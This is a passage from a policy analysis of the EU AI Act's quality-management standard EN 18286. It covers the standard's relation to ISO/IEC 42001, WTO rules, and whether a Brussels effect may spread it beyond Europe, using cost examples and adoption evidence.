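Article 40(3) of the AI Act, however, requires participants in standardisation to take account of existing international standards that are "consistent with Union values, fundamental rights and interests". This is a weaker duty than using a standard as a basis, and the condition about values lets JTC 21 set aside a text that fails to protect people's rights.

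The two rules are compatible if ISO/IEC 42001 is inadequate for the EU's purpose. A country that challenged the EU would probably have to prove that the standard is adequate. In 2001 Peru challenged an EU rule that reserved the name "sardines" for one species, and in 2002 the WTO's Appellate Body held that Peru had to show that the international standard was effective and appropriate. Peru did this for fish labels, but it would be harder to do for a management standard under which a company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. There is also some doubt about whether the agreement covers AI software that companies supply as an online service.

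The commercial argument for one global standard is stronger than the legal one. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, writing before the Act was adopted, noted that companies operating globally prefer international standards because they create a level playing field. Kanevskaia (2025), in *European Harmonised Standards under the EU AI Act*, likewise connects standards with predictability and global trade. A firm that sells the same hiring software in Toronto, Berlin and Singapore would rather train its staff on one set of procedures and pay for one audit. Small firms have the most to gain because they have fewer people to share the work. JTC 21 accepts part of this argument. In its 2024 work programme, it called for using international text wherever possible to limit divergence and save time.

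The reply is that using ISO/IEC 42001 as the single standard would lower protection in the EU. If complying with it gave a presumption of conformity, the Toronto company could accept the bias in its software for commercial reasons, and the authority would have to prove that this broke the law. SC 42 could in principle write a stricter standard, but it would need the agreement of countries whose own laws do not require one.

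This objection is convincing for risk management and for deciding how much bias is acceptable. It is much weaker for terminology, log formats and methods of measuring accuracy, where a common text would save companies money without setting how much harm they are allowed to cause. The duplication may also cost less than companies fear, because a firm can run both standards through one management system and reuse most of its records.

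## Do the standards carry EU rules beyond Europe?

EN 18286 could spread beyond the EU in four ways. Companies that need it for European customers might choose to apply it to all their products, which would be a de facto Brussels effect. Foreign lawmakers, regulators or public buyers could refer to it in their own rules, which would come close to a de jure one. Members of CEN and CENELEC outside the EU adopt it as a national standard, and SC 42 could take European text into an ISO/IEC standard. These last two routes fit neither term well, because standards bodies don't sell AI systems or pass laws.

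The Commission cited the standard only in October 2026, and providers of hiring software have until December 2027 to comply, so few companies have had to decide whether to apply it outside Europe. The argument that they will is so far based mostly on economic reasoning and on what happened with other products.

### Is one system for all markets cheaper?

*The Brussels Effect* (Bradford, 2012) sets out five conditions under which EU rules spread through markets. The EU market must be too large for companies to abandon. The EU must have the capacity to write and enforce rules, and the political will to make them strict. The rules must apply to something that cannot easily move away to escape them, such as consumers rather than capital. Serving the EU separately from other markets must cost companies too much.

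The first four conditions hold reasonably well for hiring software. The EU has about 450 million people, the Act is strict, and a German employer can't move its vacancies to Singapore to avoid more expensive screening software. Enforcement is less certain. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) notes that the Commission expected the Act to require only one to 25 extra staff in each member state.

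The condition about cost is the hardest to meet, because companies can often alter software for one market cheaply. Tesla, for example, used a software update to restrict its driver-assistance system in Europe and left its cars elsewhere unchanged. A website can tell only its EU visitors that they are talking to a chatbot. The Toronto company could also run the same bias test on every release and apply a stricter pass mark only to the German one.

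A quality management system is harder to split by market because it governs how people work, including who may approve a design change, what engineers record about training data and how the company deals with suppliers. If the same engineers maintain one code base for Germany and Canada, they can't easily follow EN 18286 for Germany alone. The company would have to separate the code or make its staff follow two sets of procedures.

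Siegmann and Anderljung used quality management as an example of this choice. A company with one system must either upgrade it for all markets or create a second, while a company that already runs separate systems can upgrade just the European one. They cited an estimate from a study for the Commission that a new system costs €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. A company that sells in the EU has to pay the setup cost anyway, so its decision about other markets depends on the cost of extending the system.

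In this invented example, extending EN 18286 to Canada would cost the Toronto company €20,000 a year in general administration, plus €2,000 for each Canadian customer for monitoring and records. Keeping a separate Canadian system would cost €90,000 a year, regardless of the number of customers.

| Canadian customers | Annual cost of extending EN 18286 | Annual cost of a separate system | Cheaper choice |
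|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | €60,000 | €90,000 | Extend |
| 35 | €90,000 | €90,000 | No difference |
| 100 | €220,000 | €90,000 | Separate |

With these numbers, the company extends the European system if it has fewer than 35 Canadian customers. If each customer would pay €1,000 more a year for the extra assurance, the break-even point rises to 70. The effect is therefore likely to be weaker in companies that do most of their business outside the EU, unless customers there value the standard.

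The company could also extend only part of the system, for example by using the same approval procedures and document control for all its software but monitoring the product after sale only in Germany. The enquiry draft of EN 18286 allowed geographic boundaries, so the company may be able to do this without losing conformity in the EU. This would probably be the cheapest arrangement for many companies, but applicants in Canada would gain less from it than from full adoption.

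Customers can also pass requirements down a supply chain. After the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in 2018, Microsoft required all its suppliers to comply with it, and multinational clients put similar pressure on Australian software firms with no EU customers. A multinational employer could ask a Canadian supplier to follow EN 18286, even for software the employer uses only in Canada. So far there is no public example of this, or of a company extending the standard on its own initiative.

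### Two forecasts from 2022

Siegmann and Anderljung expected a de facto effect for some high-risk systems and some requirements. They were most confident about medical devices, because manufacturers tend to sell one version worldwide and would have to repeat expensive studies if they changed it. They also thought the effect was likely for risk management, since a company that sets up a process for the EU would often use it everywhere. They expected little effect on credit scoring, where companies already adapt to national rules. They were unsure about software for hiring and managing workers, partly because the traits that predict a good employee may differ between countries and lead companies to train separate models.

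They based part of their optimism on CE marking, which manufacturers use to declare that a product meets EU requirements. Most companies that need the mark follow CEN and CENELEC standards. Shoppers in New Zealand, which has no safety mark of its own, came to treat the CE mark as a sign of quality. This suggests that customers abroad may value EU compliance. But shoppers can see the CE mark on a toy, while job applicants rarely know which software ranks them, let alone which quality system its maker uses.

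In Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* (2022), Alex Engler argued that the effect would be more limited. He agreed that manufacturers of regulated products would often follow EU rules worldwide, because changing a production line for one market is expensive. In hiring and other services, he expected the Act to affect international platforms more widely than local software. LinkedIn's recommendation models use data from a network that crosses borders, so a change made for Europe would affect the whole platform. A firm that builds separate models to screen CVs for different employers and languages could apply the Act only to the European ones. It might keep logs everywhere, since that costs little once the tool exists, but Engler expected many companies not to pay for human oversight and active quality management outside the EU.

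The two forecasts therefore differ on quality management systems, the subject of EN 18286. Both have a point, because a quality system includes both shared procedures and work that a company must repeat for each product. The shared procedures are expensive to duplicate and likely to spread beyond Europe. Repeated work, such as testing and monitoring, costs more with every additional model and is easier to confine to Europe.

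The main test of both forecasts can't happen until the high-risk rules apply, but some of the conditions have already changed. Siegmann and Anderljung counted moving first among the EU's advantages, and the delay has reduced that lead. Engler expected foreign companies to shape the European rules through international standards bodies. They did push for ISO/IEC 42001, but JTC 21 wrote its own quality management standard, so the EU kept more control than he predicted.

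Later writers have mostly been sceptical. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, an academic article written after the Act was adopted, says it is too soon to judge empirically but argues that the nature of the AI market and the form of the Act make a strong effect less likely. *Brussels Side-Effect*, written when the Act was still a proposal, predicted that the Act would spread but carry limited protection of fundamental rights, because it follows the model of product safety law. That worry is reasonable for EN 18286, because a company could use the standard's procedures worldwide and still accept a gap between women and men in Canada that it would have to reduce in Germany.

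### National adoption outside the EU

The United Kingdom is the clearest case of adoption outside the EU. BSI published the standard as BS EN 18286:2026 on 23 July 2026, eleven days after the adoption date that Digital Policy Alert gives for the European text. As a member of CEN, BSI had to adopt the standard and must withdraw any British standard that conflicts with it.

This spreads the text but does not show that anyone in Britain wants to follow it at home. The UK has no general AI law and leaves AI to its existing regulators. BSI's catalogue entry, *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026), lists customer and investor confidence among the benefits but also advertises "reliable access to applicable EU markets". A second BSI notice, *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026), is likewise aimed at firms that develop or supply high-risk systems in the European market. A British company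 that buys the standard to sell in Germany is complying with EU law, which is not a Brussels effect.

Britain also helped write the standard. BSI says its experts led the work with those of other national bodies, so Britain's adoption of it is only partly a case of a country taking on rules from elsewhere. A better test of EU influence would be whether British companies without EU customers start using the standard, or whether a British regulator recommends it.

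### From European text to international standard

European standards have become international ones before. Siegmann and Anderljung cite two from machinery safety, EN 292 on basic design principles, which became ISO 12100, and EN 1050 on risk assessment, which became ISO 14121 (their 2022 report misprints both ISO numbers). ISO later merged these two standards. A manufacturer using the international standard could then be following text that began in Europe, even in a country with no link to EU law.

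The precedent is encouraging for the EU, but events happened in a different order. CEN published EN 292 in 1991, when international work on the subject was only beginning. In AI, ISO/IEC 42001 appeared 31 months before EN 18286, and in the documented cases the European committee has taken standards from the international one. JTC 21 adopted ISO/IEC 42001 and is adopting ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for certification bodies. Its public enquiry ran from 11 August to 10 October 2026, according to CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 42006* (2026).

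SC 42 could still use parts of EN 18286 when it revises ISO/IEC 42001, which should come up for review by 2028 under ISO's five-year cycle. An ISO draft normally needs two-thirds of the votes cast by the committee's participating members, and fails if more than a quarter of all votes are negative. Each country votes separately, so EU countries together can have far more votes than the United States or China. But a minority of countries can block a European clause they dislike, and they are more likely to do so if the text is much stricter than most members' own laws.

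Siegmann and Anderljung found that the EU had long had considerable influence in ISO, partly because it prepares standards more centrally than the US does. They also noted that China had become much more active there since 2012 and that US officials were calling for a larger American role in AI standards. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the US government said it would use its position in standards bodies to promote approaches that favour innovation and to counter Chinese influence. A proposal to add EU-style duties to ISO/IEC 42001 would probably meet American opposition.

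The EU faces a risk even if the international committee cooperates. Siegmann and Anderljung warned that convergence could produce international standards weaker than the EU's rules and so reduce the Brussels effect. A separate European text such as EN 18286 avoids that outcome, but a text written around one law is harder to export. JTC 21's draft defined quality as compliance with the AI Act, which SC 42 could not do in a global standard.

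### Foreign laws, regulators and public buyers

Foreign governments have copied EU product rules. According to Siegmann and Anderljung, New Zealand incorporated the EU's conformity marking standards into its national law, especially in industries that export to Europe. China introduced its own "CCC" mark in 2003 on a similar model. Countries had reason to do this, because matching rules made it easier for their manufacturers to sell in the EU.

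Other countries have copied the AI Act less. Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* treats Chile as an example of a country copying it in legislation, but *Burying the Brussels Effect*, an article from the Center for European Policy Analysis, argues that the Act has had little global impact. It cites the legal scholar Ugo Pagallo, who blames the Act's complexity. The Act combines product-safety audits, fundamental-rights tests and voluntary codes in one law, which makes it hard for other countries to copy.

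A government that copied the Act might not refer to EN 18286. A Chilean regulator that referred to it would have to replace the standard's links to EU law, such as the duty to report serious incidents to European authorities. The regulator could refer to an international standard without doing this, and governments elsewhere are adopting international standards. The Bureau of Indian Standards has adopted ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894 (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026). Japan adopted ISO/IEC 42006 on 20 August 2026, a month after EN 18286 came out (JSA, *JIS Q 42006:2026*, 2026). No foreign law, regulator or public tender is yet known to require EN 18286.

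Governments that adopted European standards could also face objections from the United States. The US Trade Representative has complained for years in its annual reports on trade barriers that the EU favours European standards over international ones and encourages other countries to do the same. A country negotiating a trade agreement with the United States might find ISO/IEC 42001 the easier choice.

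### The head start of ISO/IEC 42001

Outside the EU, EN 18286 competes with standards that companies already use. A customer in Toronto gains nothing from a presumption of conformity under EU law, but may well recognise an ISO certificate. Anda Bologa, writing for CEPA in 2026, called ISO/IEC 42001 "AI's first global trust mark". Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM hold certificates for it, though some cover only parts of their AI operations. Bologa expects companies to adopt both standards, using the ISO certificate worldwide and EN 18286 for the AI Act. If she is right, EN 18286 will be used mostly in Europe.

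The other competitor is the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance from NIST, the US standards agency. It has no official certificate comparable to the one for ISO/IEC 42001. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026) reports a survey that asked organisations what influenced their practices. In 2025, 36 per cent named ISO/IEC 42001 and 33 per cent named the NIST framework. Both were new entries that year, so the survey shows no trend for them. The GDPR was still the most common answer at 60 per cent, down from 65 per cent in 2024. A binding EU law can evidently influence many organisations, but the figure does not separate those that had to comply from those that chose to.

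The number of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates in each country is unclear. ISO's annual survey is the usual source for such counts, but the standard is not among the 16 that Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) lists for the 2024 edition. *LAAF* (2026), a paper on accountability for AI applications, describes the evidence of adoption as thin because accredited certification began only in 2024 and 2025. The certification infrastructure is growing, and in March 2026 BSI (2026) announced that it had added US accreditation to its British and Dutch accreditations. But a list of well-known certificate holders does not show how common certification is among ordinary companies.

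### What would count as evidence?

Even an accurate count of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates would not measure the Brussels effect, because SC 42 did not write the standard for the AI Act and organisations have other reasons to want a certificate. KPMG Canada (2026) gave as its reasons questions from business leaders, boards and regulators, and experience it could share with clients. Bahrain's Council of Representatives also obtained a certificate, according to SGS's *Certifying the First Legislative Body Worldwide Against ISO/IEC 42001* (2026), although as a parliament it has no AI products to sell in Europe. Saudi Arabia's standards agency, which uses AI in its laboratories, told BSI that its certificate reflected a commitment to responsible AI.

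The AI Act may still have encouraged some companies to seek ISO certification early to prepare for it. In that case, EU law would have created demand for AI governance, but the companies would have adopted international rules.

A company that applied EN 18286 to products it never sold in the EU would be much better evidence, though its reasons would matter. If it did so because one system was cheaper than two, that would be the de facto effect Bradford described. If a company with no European business adopted the standard simply because it thought it was well written, the standard would have spread without the market pressure her theory depends on. Siegmann and Anderljung use "Brussels effect" for both, which is one reason their conclusions can sound stronger than those of writers who use the narrower definition.

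Researchers could also look for features that distinguish the European text. Siegmann and Anderljung describe how the legal scholar Graham Greenleaf did this for privacy law in 2012. He searched 33 laws from outside Europe for ten elements that appeared in the EU's 1995 data protection directive but not in two earlier international agreements. Nineteen contained at least seven of the ten, and thirteen contained at least nine. Countries could have arrived at one or two of these elements independently, but such a close match is hard to explain without European influence.

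The same method would work for quality management. BSI says the subjects of EN 18286 include consultation on fundamental rights and the reporting of serious incidents. If these two appeared together in a Canadian procurement rule, a revised ISO/IEC 42001 or a company's procedures for customers outside Europe, the European standard would be a plausible source.

Studying companies also requires a comparison group. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 40 of 100 Canadian software firms with EU customers monitored their products after sale in Canada, and so did 35 of 100 similar firms without EU customers. Sales to the EU could then account for a difference of only five percentage points, and most of the monitoring would have some other cause. The comparison might understate the total effect of EU rules, because they could also influence the second group through suppliers or Canadian law.

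Once the hiring rules apply, the companies' own documents may be the simplest evidence. A provider that follows EN 18286 has to define what its quality management system covers, so its documents should show whether it has included customers outside the EU. Companies do not have to publish these documents, so researchers will probably have to ask for them.
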